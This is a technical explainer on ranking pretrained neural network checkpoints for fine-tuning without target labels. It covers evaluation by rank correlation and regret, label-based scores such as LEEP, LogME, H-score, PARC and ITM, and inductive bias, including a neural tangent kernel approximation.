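# Choosing a Pretrained Checkpoint for Fine-Tuning Without Labelled Target Data

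## What is being chosen, and what can be known without labels?

Developers usually train a neural network in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from a large, general dataset, such as the 1.3 million labelled photographs of ImageNet or a crawl of the web. In fine-tuning, training continues on a smaller dataset for one task, such as sorting tissue scans or answering questions about tax law. The source is the pretraining data or task, and the target is the data or task the model has to adapt to. Fine-tuning starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network's weights at one moment in training. Public repositories hold millions of checkpoints, and a single pretraining run can produce dozens more, because developers commonly save the weights at intervals.

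The choice of checkpoint matters. Li, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Neural Checkpoints*, fine-tuned 16 image networks with the same architecture but different pretraining. Most were far more accurate than the same network trained from scratch, but a few were less accurate. The best checkpoint varied by target task.

With enough labelled target examples (inputs with the right answer attached), one can try each candidate checkpoint and compare the results. Often the labels do not exist yet. A hospital may have scans that no specialist has read, and a company that publishes a general-purpose model cannot know what its users will do with it. Fine-tuning usually needs labels eventually, so the label-free problem arises mostly because the checkpoint must be chosen before the labels are available, or because there are too few to use any on the choice.

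### Backbone, head and linear probe

A network of this kind has two parts. The backbone is the stack of layers that turns an input into features, a list of perhaps one or two thousand numbers describing it. The head is the final layer, which turns features into a prediction. A head trained on ImageNet has a thousand outputs, one for each category, so it doesn't fit a task with two categories, and fine-tuning begins by discarding it.

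Munn and Wei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, write the pretrained network as σ(vᵀφ_θ(x)), where φ_θ is the backbone with weights θ, v contains the head's weights, and σ converts raw outputs into probabilities. To adapt the network, they replace v with a new head u, randomly initialized at u₀, and start training from (u₀, θ*), where θ* denotes the checkpoint's backbone weights. Only θ* carries over from pretraining, so choosing a checkpoint means choosing θ*.

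θ* can then be adapted in different ways, and a criterion that predicts accuracy under one may fail to predict it under another. Full fine-tuning trains all the weights. A linear probe freezes the backbone and trains only a linear classifier on its features, so it measures the features more directly, as *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) points out. Limited fine-tuning lies between the two. Munn and Wei train the head normally but give the backbone a smaller learning rate, while *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* has a variant that trains every weight on fewer examples. *Which Model to Transfer?* (Renggli, Pinto and colleagues, 2020) reports that accuracy can differ widely between a fully fine-tuned model and a classifier trained with little compute on frozen features, so it is always worth checking which of these accuracies a study measured.

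### The ranking problem

Li, Jia and colleagues give the clearest formal statement of the problem. Take a set of checkpoints θ₁, …, θₘ and a target task t. Let G(θᵢ, t) be the test accuracy of checkpoint i on the task after attaching a new linear head, fine-tuning the network under a range of training settings and keeping the best result. These m accuracies give the true ranking of the checkpoints. A transferability score R(θᵢ, t) is a number computed within a fixed compute budget, well below what fine-tuning every checkpoint would require. The aim is a score whose ranking matches the true one as closely as possible, averaged over many tasks so that one lucky task cannot make a score look good.

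A label-free criterion is a score R computed without the target labels. It may use the weights, the source data if they are available, and sometimes target inputs. Computing the true accuracies G still requires labels, so researchers test a criterion on a labelled dataset, hiding the labels while they compute R and restoring them to compute G. All the evidence therefore comes from tasks that are already labelled, mostly well-known benchmarks, and applying it to an unlabelled task assumes that the results carry over.

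A criterion that uses only unlabelled inputs must rank the checkpoints identically for every task on those inputs, even if the best starting points differ. For example, the same photographs of birds can be used to identify the species or to tell whether the bird is in flight. Such a criterion can work only to the extent that checkpoints that suit the inputs also suit the questions people tend to ask about them. Checkpoints differ in inductive bias (everything other than the training data that makes a learner prefer some solutions to others), and unlabelled inputs provide only partial evidence of whether that bias suits the task.

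### Model zoos and training trajectories

The candidates come from one of two places. One is a model zoo, a collection of pretrained models that can differ in architecture, pretraining data and training objective all at once. The largest is Hugging Face, a public repository whose *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late 2026. As a smaller example, Renggli and colleagues worked with a pool of 46 image models: 15 architectures trained on ImageNet, 16 specialists trained on different slices of a much larger photo collection, and 15 models with assorted training objectives. They note that the user of such a pool controls none of these choices and cannot access the original training data.

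A training trajectory is the ordered series of checkpoints from a single pretraining run. The checkpoints share the same architecture, data and objective, and differ only in the amount of training. Whoever ran the pretraining normally still has the source data. *Which Model to Transfer?*, a survey by Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2024), divides the field by access to this data, into source-free and source-dependent methods.

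The order of checkpoints in a pretraining trajectory is useful information for choosing among them. *Neural Coherence* (Guiroy, Richter and colleagues, 2025) argues that finding the best model in a structured sequence is much easier than estimating how well each member of an unordered set will generalise. It assumes that error on the target falls during pretraining, reaches a minimum, and then rises. If so, a method only has to find the turning point and does not need to estimate the error itself. Models in a zoo have no such order, so each must be scored separately. Differences in model size can also account for much of a zoo's ranking, as *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) shows.

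Real collections of candidates can include both separate training runs and several checkpoints from the same run. One group in *Ranking Neural Checkpoints* has 12 checkpoints, four saved during training on each of three source datasets. The fully converged checkpoint was not always the best starting point. On a medical imaging task, the ImageNet network saved at 270,000 training steps beat the one saved at 300,000.

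"Checkpoint selection" can also mean choosing which checkpoint to keep from a fine-tuning run. The subject here is which pretrained checkpoint to start from. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied the choice of which to keep in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using 60 fine-tuning runs for mathematics. With around 300 validation examples per run, their two better rules gained 0.01 and 0.15 percentage points over keeping the last checkpoint, and both confidence intervals included zero. These figures don't bear directly on the choice of a starting checkpoint, because measuring the value of each candidate requires a separate fine-tuning run, while checkpoints saved during fine-tuning can be tested as they are.

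### Levels of information about the target

"Without labels" covers several situations, from complete ignorance of the target to thousands of its inputs. They allow quite different calculations.

| Known about the target | What a criterion can use | Questions at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (source data only) | Loss on pretraining data, or how the loss behaves near the saved weights | Can a checkpoint be chosen from pretraining data alone? Is a language model's last checkpoint the best one to fine-tune? |
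| A text description | Results of the candidates on tasks that resemble it | Can similarity to earlier tasks replace target labels? |
| A few unlabelled inputs | Coarse statistics of activations, followed along a run | Can a few unlabelled target inputs pick a checkpoint from a training run? |
| Many unlabelled inputs | The candidates' predictions, or the shape of their feature clouds | Can the candidates' own predictions replace target labels? Does the geometry of unlabelled features predict transfer? |
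| A few labels | A small, noisy validation set | How are checkpoints ranked when target labels are available? |
| Full labels | Label-based scores, linear probes, fine-tuning itself | How are checkpoints ranked when target labels are available? |

Munn and Wei use only source data because the target is often unknown during pretraining. Even a written description of the target helps. Cai, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLens*, rank models using descriptions of the dataset and the candidates, combined with 1.62 million published evaluation records on 47,000 models, without running any candidate on the target data. This may be the only practical approach for a very large set of candidates, since even one pass of the target inputs through every model would take too much compute.

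The number of unlabelled target inputs a criterion needs depends on the statistics it estimates. Guiroy and colleagues report good selections with as few as five inputs. They reduce each layer's activations to four averages and compare these with the same averages on source data. A matrix of features from five images has rank five at most, whatever the backbone, so any criterion based on the spread of features over hundreds of dimensions needs a far larger sample.

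Most published scores, including LEEP and LogME, require target labels. Ding and colleagues describe label-free scores as a recent development. Even a few labels may help considerably. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) compares several quantities that can be computed during pretraining, finds that a single one may not be enough to choose a checkpoint, and suggests periodic checks on a small validation set from the target task.

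These levels are not strictly ordered, because access to the source data is a separate matter. The laboratory that trained a model can run a method that compares source with target using only five target scans, while someone who has 50,000 unlabelled scans but downloaded the model from a model zoo without its source data cannot.

### The cost of trying everything, and the usual defaults

Fine-tuning every candidate and keeping the best is impossible without labels, and even with them it takes a lot of computation. *Model Selection with Model Zoo via Graph Learning* (Li, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning 185 models on a single dataset took 1,178 GPU hours, or about 6.4 hours per model. By the paper's count, Hugging Face had 7,411 image classification models at the time. Fine-tuning all of them on one dataset at the same rate would take about 47,000 GPU hours, or more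 than five years on one GPU.

In a zoo, the popular rule of thumb is to take the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy or, if that is unavailable, the one with the largest pretraining dataset, and to break ties by size. Renggli and colleagues call such rules task-agnostic because they return the same model for every task. On a trajectory, one default is to take the last checkpoint, or the one after a number of epochs (passes through the data) that has worked well before. The other is source validation, which chooses the checkpoint that does best on held-out pretraining data. In a long run on plentiful data, these two defaults often pick nearly the same checkpoint because the held-out loss tends to keep falling until the end.

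Both trajectory defaults are label-free criteria. The last-checkpoint rule scores each checkpoint by its step count, and source validation scores it by its performance on the source. Both require almost no compute, so a more elaborate criterion is worth computing only if it outperforms them.

A checkpoint with lower pretraining loss can perform worse after fine-tuning. In *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings (EEG), one model's pretraining loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079 between epochs 29 and 49, while its accuracy after full fine-tuning fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. For another model, the accuracy of a linear probe on frozen features dropped from 52.98% to 51.71% as the loss went down. The loss here is training loss, so this is not quite a test of source validation. *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science* (2026), on models of the particle sprays that physicists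 call jets, comes closer. Its main results start from the checkpoint with the lowest pretraining validation loss, which is source validation in practice. When the researchers fine-tuned a series of checkpoints, performance at recognising top quarks peaked well before pretraining had converged, then levelled off or declined. They ran each fine-tuning only once, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

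Language models sometimes show the same pattern. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model became a worse starting point once pretraining passed 2.5 trillion tokens (word fragments). In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on a science test after further training in mathematics, while one at 4.9 trillion scored 29.8% after further training in the same subject.

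### Rank correlation and regret

Two kinds of measurement tell how well a criterion has done. Rank correlation compares whole orderings. Kendall's tau goes through every pair of checkpoints and checks whether the score and the true accuracy put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs)

It is 1 for perfect agreement, −1 for a complete reversal and around 0 for a score unrelated to accuracy. Spearman's rho, the other common choice, uses the difference between each checkpoint's two ranks.

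Regret measures only the quality of the decision. It is the fine-tuned accuracy of the best available checkpoint minus that of the checkpoint the criterion selected. The best checkpoint in hindsight is called the oracle. Nobody can use the oracle to choose, since finding it requires fine-tuning every checkpoint, but its accuracy is the upper limit for any selection method.

The two can disagree badly. Suppose five checkpoints reach 90, 70, 69, 68 and 67 percent after fine-tuning. Score A swaps the first two and orders the rest correctly. Score B puts the best checkpoint first and reverses the order of the other four.

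| | Accuracy of selected checkpoint | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 70 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 20 points |
| Score B | 90 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 points |

There are ten pairs of checkpoints. Score A orders nine correctly, for a correlation of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, but its one mistake leads to choosing a checkpoint that is 20 points less accurate than the best. Score B orders only the four pairs that include the best checkpoint correctly, for a correlation of (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2, but it still selects the best checkpoint. B is therefore the better score for choosing one model to fine-tune, even though A's correlation is excellent and B's is worse than guessing.

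Many studies use a weighted tau that counts pairs near the top more heavily. A common weight for a pair is 1/(r+1) + 1/(s+1), where r and s are the true ranks of the two checkpoints, counted from zero. Dividing by the total weight gives 0.67 for score A and 0.16 for score B. The gap narrows, but A is still well ahead because the weights depend only on rank, not on how many points of accuracy separate one rank from the next.

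Regret depends on how many candidates one fine-tunes. Renggli and colleagues define the regret of a shortlist as the oracle's expected accuracy minus that of the best model on the list. With two models, score A's shortlist includes the best checkpoint, so its regret falls to zero. They also divide regret by the selected model's error rate to make easy and hard tasks comparable. For score A with a single pick, this relative regret is 20/30, or 67%. On two of their model pools, one of smaller networks and one of specialists, the task-agnostic default had a relative regret above 25% on about 30% of datasets.

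## How are checkpoints ranked when target labels are available?

With target labels, one can measure directly how well a checkpoint's outputs separate the target classes. The simplest way is to train a linear probe, but most published scores don't require even that. They are calculated by running the labelled inputs through the checkpoint once and measuring how closely its outputs agree with the labels. *Benchmarking Transferability* (Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh, 2025) lists this dependence on labels first among the field's limitations. The formulas below show the target labels in bold because a label-free criterion has to replace them or do without them.

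### Scores that use the source classes

The original head of an ImageNet checkpoint has the wrong classes for the target task, but its predictions can still be informative. For example, if nearly all the tissue scans it classifies as jellyfish are malignant, a "jellyfish" prediction helps identify malignant scans.

Negative conditional entropy (NCE) is the earliest score of this kind. Tran, Nguyen and Hassner (2019), in *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks*, started from two sets of labels for the same inputs, such as photographs of faces labelled both by person and by facial attributes. They needed no trained model. With z for the source label and y for the target label,

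NCE = Σ P̂(**y**, z) log [ P̂(**y**, z) / P̂(z) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of labels and P̂(y, z) is the share of inputs that have both. NCE is 0 if the source label always determines the target label, and it becomes more negative the less the source label reveals. Tran and colleagues proved a guarantee for a head retrained on frozen source features. Its average log-likelihood (the log of the probability it gives to the correct label) is at least the source model's own average log-likelihood plus NCE, provided that training finds the best solution.

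Someone choosing a checkpoint rarely has source labels for the target inputs, so in *LEEP*, Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020) computed NCE with the checkpoint's most probable source class as z. Their own score, the log expected empirical prediction (LEEP), uses all the source-class probabilities and takes three steps to compute.

1. Run each target input xᵢ through the checkpoint, including its source head, and record the probability p(z | xᵢ) of each source class.
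2. Estimate how often each source class occurs together with each target label:

   P̂(**y**, z) = (1/n) Σ p(z | xᵢ), summed over the inputs whose label is **y**

   Dividing by P̂(z), the total for that source class over all labels, gives P̂(**y** | z).
3. Use these proportions to predict each input's label from its source classes, and average the log of the probability given to the correct label:

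   LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ log Σ_z P̂(**y**ᵢ | z) p(z | xᵢ)

LEEP is never positive, and values closer to zero are better.

For example, a checkpoint with two source classes gives four images probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 for the first class. The images' target labels are a, a, b and b. The first-class probabilities sum to 1.7 for the images labelled a and 0.3 for those labelled b, so P̂(a | first class) = 1.7/2 = 0.85. By symmetry, P̂(b | second class) is also 0.85. The correct label for the first image gets a probability of 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78. The correct labels for the other three get 0.71, 0.71 and 0.78, and the average of the four logarithms is about −0.295.

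Now suppose the labels are a, b, a, b. The images labelled a and b contribute 1.1 and 0.9 to the first source class, so P̂(a | first class) falls to 0.55. The correct labels get probabilities of 0.54, 0.47, 0.47 and 0.54, and LEEP is about −0.686. Giving each label a probability of 0.5 would score −0.693. The images and the checkpoint's outputs are the same in both cases, so the change in LEEP comes only from the labels.

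Nguyen and colleagues show that LEEP cannot exceed the average log-likelihood of the best new head on the frozen features, as long as the possible heads include LEEP's own predictor. They also tested LEEP on nine ImageNet networks, using CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories, as the target. LEEP predicted accuracy well when they retrained only the head. After full fine-tuning, none of the measures they compared, including LEEP, NCE and ImageNet accuracy, predicted it well.

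The paper's highest correlations, above 0.94, come from a different test, where the checkpoint stays the same and the target task varies. These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The 200 target tasks had between 2 and 100 classes, and both LEEP and accuracy tend to fall as the number of classes rises. When Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2021) ran a similar test in *Newer is not always better* but measured accuracy relative to random guessing, LEEP's correlation was −0.95.

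### Scores that use the features

Developers pretrain many backbones without labels, for example by training the network to reconstruct hidden patches of an image or match two crops of the same photograph. These self-supervised backbones have no source classes, so the z in NCE and LEEP does not exist. Language models pretrained on raw text have the same problem.

Li, Jia and colleagues proposed one workaround, N-LEEP, in *Ranking Neural Checkpoints*. As Ding and colleagues explain in their survey, N-LEEP replaces the output layer with a Gaussian mixture model, which sorts the target features into overlapping clusters. It then uses the probability that an input belongs to each cluster in place of the source-class probabilities. The clustering needs no labels, but the remaining steps do. The H-score, LogME and PARC don't use source classes and instead compare the features directly with the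 labels.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Transferability in Task Transfer Learning*, a paper first presented in 2019, define the H-score as

H = tr( cov(f)⁻¹ cov(E[f | **y**]) )

Here f is an input's feature vector, cov is a covariance matrix, and tr sums a matrix's diagonal. The score uses two covariance matrices. The first is the covariance of all the features, and the second is the covariance after each input's features are replaced by their class average, E[f | y]. Multiplying the second matrix by the inverse of the first and taking the trace gives, roughly, the share of the features' variation that lies between classes, summed over all independent directions. A high score means that the classes are far apart relative to the features' overall spread.

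Bao and colleagues derive this score from the lowest log-loss that a classifier can reach on fixed features, using an approximation for weakly dependent variables. This interpretation is exact only if the newly trained layers are linear. *Exploiting Task Relationships in Continual Learning via Transferability-Aware Task Embeddings*, a 2025 paper, uses the score to build numerical descriptions of tasks, partly because the score needs no source data.

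LogME, the logarithm of maximum evidence, asks how probable the labels are under a linear model of the features. Simply fitting the best linear model would be misleading, because with more features than examples it can fit almost any labels. You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, average over all possible weight vectors w instead:

p(**y** | F) = ∫ p(w) p(**y** | F, w) dw

F is the matrix of features, with one row for each of the n inputs and one column for each of the D features. You and colleagues assume that the weights follow a normal distribution with variance 1/α, and that each label equals the linear prediction plus normal noise with variance 1/β. The integral then has an exact solution:

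log p(**y** | F) = (n/2) log β + (D/2) log α − (n/2) log 2π − (β/2) ‖Fm − **y**‖² − (α/2) mᵀm − ½ log |A|

where A = αI + βFᵀF and m = βA⁻¹Fᵀ**y**. The vector m holds the average weights once the labels are known. The term ‖Fm − y‖² measures how badly those weights fit the labels, and the last two terms penalise large weights and excess flexibility.

The algorithm starts with α = β = 1 and alternates between computing m and updating α and β, usually for no more than three rounds. LogME is the resulting maximum divided by n. For a classification task, You et al. turn each label into a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere, compute the score for each position, and average the scores. *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness* (2023) notes that a LogME of 1 on some task can be judged good or bad only by comparing it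 with the scores of other models on the same task.

Kaichao You and colleagues fine-tuned ten ImageNet networks on nine datasets, searching over learning rates. The weighted Kendall's tau between LogME and fine-tuned accuracy was about 0.5 at worst and 0.7 or 0.8 on most datasets. On a texture dataset, whose categories are very different from ImageNet's, LEEP and NCE had negative correlations while LogME still did reasonably well. LogME also ranked four self-supervised networks correctly on an aircraft identification task, though ranking only four models is an easy test. In one vision example, extracting features and computing LogME took 50 seconds, while fine-tuning with the search took 161,000 seconds.

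PARC, short for pairwise annotation representation comparison, works with pairs of inputs. Bolya, Mittapalli and Hoffman (2021), in *Scalable Diverse Model Selection for Accessible Transfer Learning*, reason that good features should make two images dissimilar if they have different labels. For every pair of images i and j they compute two distances:

D_features(i, j) = 1 − corr(fᵢ, fⱼ)

D_labels(i, j) = 1 − corr(**y**ᵢ, **y**ⱼ)

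In both, corr is the Pearson correlation between two vectors, and the labels are one-hot vectors. PARC is Spearman's rho between the two lists of distances. Only the second list uses labels. An older method, representation similarity analysis, computed the second list from the features of another network already trained on the target. This also requires labels and takes hours longer.

The table applies all five scores to the four images from the LEEP example. The H-score, LogME and PARC use the two source-class probabilities as features.

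| Score | Needs a source classifier? | Labels a, a, b, b | Labels a, b, a, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCE | Yes | 0 | −0.693 |
| LEEP | Yes | −0.295 | −0.686 |
| H-score | No | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| LogME | No | −0.28 | −1.06 |
| PARC | No | 1 | −0.5 |

The five scores use different scales, so only values in the same row are comparable. All five drop when the labels change, whether or not they need a source classifier.

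### Small labelled samples

A small labelled sample affects the H-score most, because computing it requires inverting a covariance matrix with one row and column per feature, and there are often one or two thousand features. With fewer examples than features, the matrix has no ordinary inverse, and small estimation errors become very large. In a simulation with 1,000 features, Ibrahim and colleagues found H-scores about 75 times the true value.

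Their remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix:

Σ_α = (1 − α) Σ + α σ I

Here σ is the average variance of a feature and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the blend. This α is unrelated to the one in LogME and is calculated from the data with a formula. The change raised the correlation from 0.03 to 0.87 when Ibrahim and colleagues predicted which five-class tasks a ResNet-50 would do well on, with 50 training images per class and only the head retrained.

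Shrinkage alone was not enough to make the H-score useful for choosing among nine different networks, because their feature vectors have different lengths. On CIFAR-100, the score's correlation with head-only accuracy was about 0.02. Projecting every network's features down to 128 dimensions raised the correlation to 0.86, compared with 0.84 for LEEP and 0.71 for LogME. Much of the H-score's poor reputation therefore comes from how earlier studies estimated it.

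LEEP remains more reliable with few examples, though not in every setting. With 50 images in each of five classes, Nguyen and colleagues found that LEEP scores had a correlation of 0.76 with fine-tuned accuracy for an ImageNet network, but only 0.40 for one pretrained on the much smaller CIFAR-10. When they gave each label a 15% chance of being wrong, the ImageNet correlation fell to 0.35.

Simple classifiers are strong competitors for ranking checkpoints when few target labels are available. Bolya and colleagues fully fine-tuned 32 networks, covering four architectures and eight source datasets, on six targets. They computed every score from at most 500 labelled images per target.

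| Method | Average correlation with fully fine-tuned accuracy |
|---|---|
| H-score | −0.05 |
| NCE | 0.02 |
| LEEP | 0.11 |
| Network depth plus log of dataset size | 0.51 |
| PARC | 0.53 |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | 0.61 |
| Logistic classifier | 0.62 |

The logistic classifier is a linear probe trained on half of the 500 images and tested on the other half. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each image the label of the image most similar to it. Both are easy to run and beat all the dedicated scores here. Bolya and colleagues found that NCE, LEEP and the H-score improved substantially with more images, so the small sample explains part of their failure.

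The depth rule uses no labels, and it did far better than LEEP, but it depends on the candidates having different architectures. When only the source dataset varied, its correlation fell to 0.07, compared with 0.68 for the logistic classifier. On a training trajectory, the rule would give every checkpoint the same score.

### Frozen features and full fine-tuning

All of these scores, and the simple classifiers too, measure the features at the end of pretraining, but full fine-tuning changes those features. A network whose features separate the classes poorly at first may improve a lot, while another may have little room to improve. This weakness doesn't matter if only a new head is trained, because the features stay frozen.

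Bolya and colleagues tested a crude correction, adding the network's depth to each score as a stand-in for the network's capacity to change. This improved every method, raising LEEP from 0.11 to 0.27 and the logistic classifier from 0.62 to 0.69. PARC reached 0.70, after the researchers had also reduced the features to 32 dimensions. Its lead over the logistic classifier with the same depth term is about as large as the variation between random samples of images. On a larger pool of 65 networks, many downloaded from public collections, PARC reached only 0.52.

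Masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of images, show the problem most clearly. *Implicit Modeling for Transferability Estimation of Vision Foundation Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that PARC and similar scores misjudge these models because their features separate classes weakly before fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, the largest masked autoencoder in the paper's pool of 20 networks had the highest accuracy on four of eleven datasets. Its size probably helped, but the frozen features don't capture size either.

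### Simulating fine-tuning

Since 2022, researchers have designed several scores to estimate how the features will be arranged after fine-tuning. Ding and colleagues call these scores dynamic, and call scores such as LEEP static. SFDA uses the labels to project the features into a space where the classes lie further apart, then adds noise to make the classification harder. PED treats fine-tuning as a physical system settling into a state of low potential energy. Other researchers approximate training by a linear model and correlate the labels with its gradients.

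Zheng and colleagues argue that such hand-made rules don't suit the variety of current networks. In their tests, SFDA and PED overrated the masked autoencoders that static scores had underrated. Their alternative, implicit transferability modelling (ITM), learns part of the simulation separately for each checkpoint-task pair.

1. Extract the target features once from the frozen backbone.
2. Assign each class a centre, a point well away from the other centres. It stands for the place where that class's features would gather after successful fine-tuning.
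3. Pass a batch of features through a small trainable layer, which represents how this checkpoint adapts to this task.
4. Move the batch towards the centres in n steps of size η, each of the form

   E_new = (I − ηC) E + ηC Ê(**y**)

E holds the current features of the batch, Ê(**y**) holds the centre for each input's label, and C holds the similarities between inputs in the batch.
5. Train the small layer, together with a classifier on the moved features, to predict **y**. The score is the classifier's accuracy on a held-out fifth of the training data.

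Because of C, similar inputs pull on one another. Those with the same label move quickly towards a common centre, but when the labels differ, the pulls conflict and the classes separate slowly. A single formula gives the result of all n steps, so the simulation needs no inner training loop.

Zheng and colleagues tested ITM on ten networks and ten image datasets, fine-tuning every network in full for 100 epochs. Four of the networks were supervised convolutional networks and six were self-supervised transformers. ITM had the highest average weighted tau, at 0.61, followed by LogME at 0.45, N-LEEP at 0.32, SFDA at 0.25, PED at 0.21 and PARC at 0.17. ETran, which combines label-based terms with an energy score, had 0.14. Computing ITM took about 8 seconds per dataset, on top of about 12 minutes for extracting features.

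ITM's advantage over LogME depends on the pool. On a set of supervised convolutional networks, ITM averaged 0.62 and LogME 0.60. In the mixed pool, ITM's biggest gains were on cats and dogs (0.73 against 0.14) and food (0.44 against 0.15), but LogME did better on Caltech-101 and Flowers. Simulating fine-tuning has therefore helped most when the pool mixes supervised and self-supervised models. The experiments did not cover checkpoints from a single run, which differ much less from one another.

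ITM also relies on labels more heavily than LEEP does. It uses them to determine which centre each input moves towards, to train the small layer and the classifier, and to measure the final accuracy. Without labels, the simulation cannot start because there are no centres to move the inputs towards.

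## What does it mean for a checkpoint's inductive bias to suit a task?

Linear probes and LEEP scores use labels from the target task to measure how well a checkpoint suits it, so we can use them without defining "suits". A label-free criterion has to estimate the fit from something else, so we need to define what it is estimating.

In fine-tuning, the training data is the target data, so everything else that shapes the solution counts as inductive bias. That includes the architecture, the learning rate, the number of training steps and the checkpoint's weights, even though those weights were learned from other data.

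### Match, checkpoint similarity and architecture similarity

Discussions of inductive bias often run together three different relations:

- A match relates a checkpoint to a task. It is good if fine-tuning from that checkpoint reaches high accuracy on the task with few labelled examples.
- Checkpoint similarity relates two checkpoints. They are similar if, after fine-tuning on the same examples, they give the same answers on new inputs, whether or not those answers are right.
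- Architecture similarity relates two network designs. They are similar if, starting from random weights, they tend to learn the same solutions from the same data.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Two checkpoints saved a thousand steps apart in the same run are usually very similar, but both may be poor starting points for tissue scans. Two networks can also be equally accurate on a task but make mistakes on different inputs.

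Most tools for comparing networks measure how similar checkpoints are. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) divides them into functional measures, which compare outputs, and representational measures, which compare internal features. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) used a well-known representational measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), to match corresponding layers of networks with different widths and different random starting weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes representations as a tractable way to compare models' inductive biases. Such a comparison can help someone reuse results from a similar model, but on its own it doesn't show whether either model suits the target.

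The amount of inductive bias is another distinct quantity. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) measures it in bits, as the information needed to reach a model's error rate on a task, and finds that different models trained on the same task provide similar amounts. Because the measure depends on the error rate, two models with equal error get equal scores even if they disagree about many individual inputs. The measure therefore reflects how well a model's bias matches the task.

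In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a network's bias comes from its architecture and how much from its initial weights. They used four architectures: a plain multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network, an LSTM (which reads its input in sequence) and a transformer. For each, they used meta-learning to search for initial weights that let the network learn a new task of a given kind in one training step. They meta-trained 430 models on three kinds of task, one of which was to tell apart 20 handwritten characters after seeing five examples of each.

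| Architecture | Random weights, 200 steps | Meta-learned weights, 1 step | Meta-learned on ancient alphabets only, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

The convolutional network was 62 points more accurate than the transformer when both started from random weights. Meta-learned initial weights cut the gap to 5 points, so two different architectures can end up with nearly the same useful bias. The gap grew again to 34 points when the meta-learning covered only ancient alphabets, so architecture mattered more when the initial weights came from less relevant experience.

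Weights that suit one set of tasks can also be worse than random weights for another. In a second experiment, Bencomo and colleagues trained networks to infer a remainder function, such as x mod 7, from noisy examples. They meta-trained the networks on moduli from 1 to 20 and tested them on moduli from 21 to 40. An LSTM that read numbers as strings of bits had the lowest mean squared error of any network on the familiar moduli, 0.018, but its error on the new ones was 112.8. The same architecture had an error of 21.8 on the new moduli after ten training steps from random weights.

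The experiment optimised the initial weights for quick adaptation, which ordinary pretraining doesn't do, and also tuned a separate learning rate for every weight, which published checkpoints don't come with. It therefore shows how much bias initial weights can hold, but they may usually hold less. Any difference in bias between checkpoints from the same training run must come from their weights.

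### A linear approximation to fine-tuning

If the weights stay close to where they started, one can calculate the match between a checkpoint and a task. Write f_w(x) for the network's output on input x and w₀ for the checkpoint's weights. For weights near w₀,

f_w(x) ≈ f_w₀(x) + ∇f_w₀(x) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f_w₀(x) lists how much the output on x changes when each weight moves slightly. The approximation keeps this gradient fixed, so it acts as a very long feature vector, and fine-tuning becomes the fitting of a linear model to it. What matters is how the gradients of different inputs compare, which the neural tangent kernel records:

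Θᵢⱼ = ∇f_w₀(xᵢ) · ∇f_w₀(xⱼ)

A training step that raises the output on input i also raises the output on input j when Θᵢⱼ is large, but leaves it unchanged when Θᵢⱼ is zero.

Deshpande, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning*, used this approximation to rank checkpoints. Take a task with two classes, put the n labels (+1 or −1) in a vector **y**, and let r be the difference between the labels and the checkpoint's initial outputs. If training minimises half the squared error with learning rate η, the squared error after time t is

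Σₖ exp(−2ηλₖt) (r · vₖ)²

The vₖ are the kernel's eigenvectors. Each is a pattern of values across the n inputs, and any labelling is a weighted sum of these patterns. The eigenvalue λₖ sets how fast the network learns the part of the labelling that lies along vₖ. The network learns the parts along the leading eigenvectors, which have the largest eigenvalues, quickly, but those with the smallest eigenvalues may take too long to learn in practice.

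The same directions enter the estimate of test error:

(1/n) **y**ᵀΘ⁻¹**y** = (1/n) Σₖ (**y** · vₖ)² / λₖ

A low value is good, and it occurs when the labelling lies mostly along the leading directions. (LogME contains a regularised version of this sum, computed on features.) The formula comes from a bound proven for wide, shallow networks with random initial weights. Pretrained networks don't meet those conditions, so Deshpande and colleagues treat the formula as an empirical score with no guarantee.

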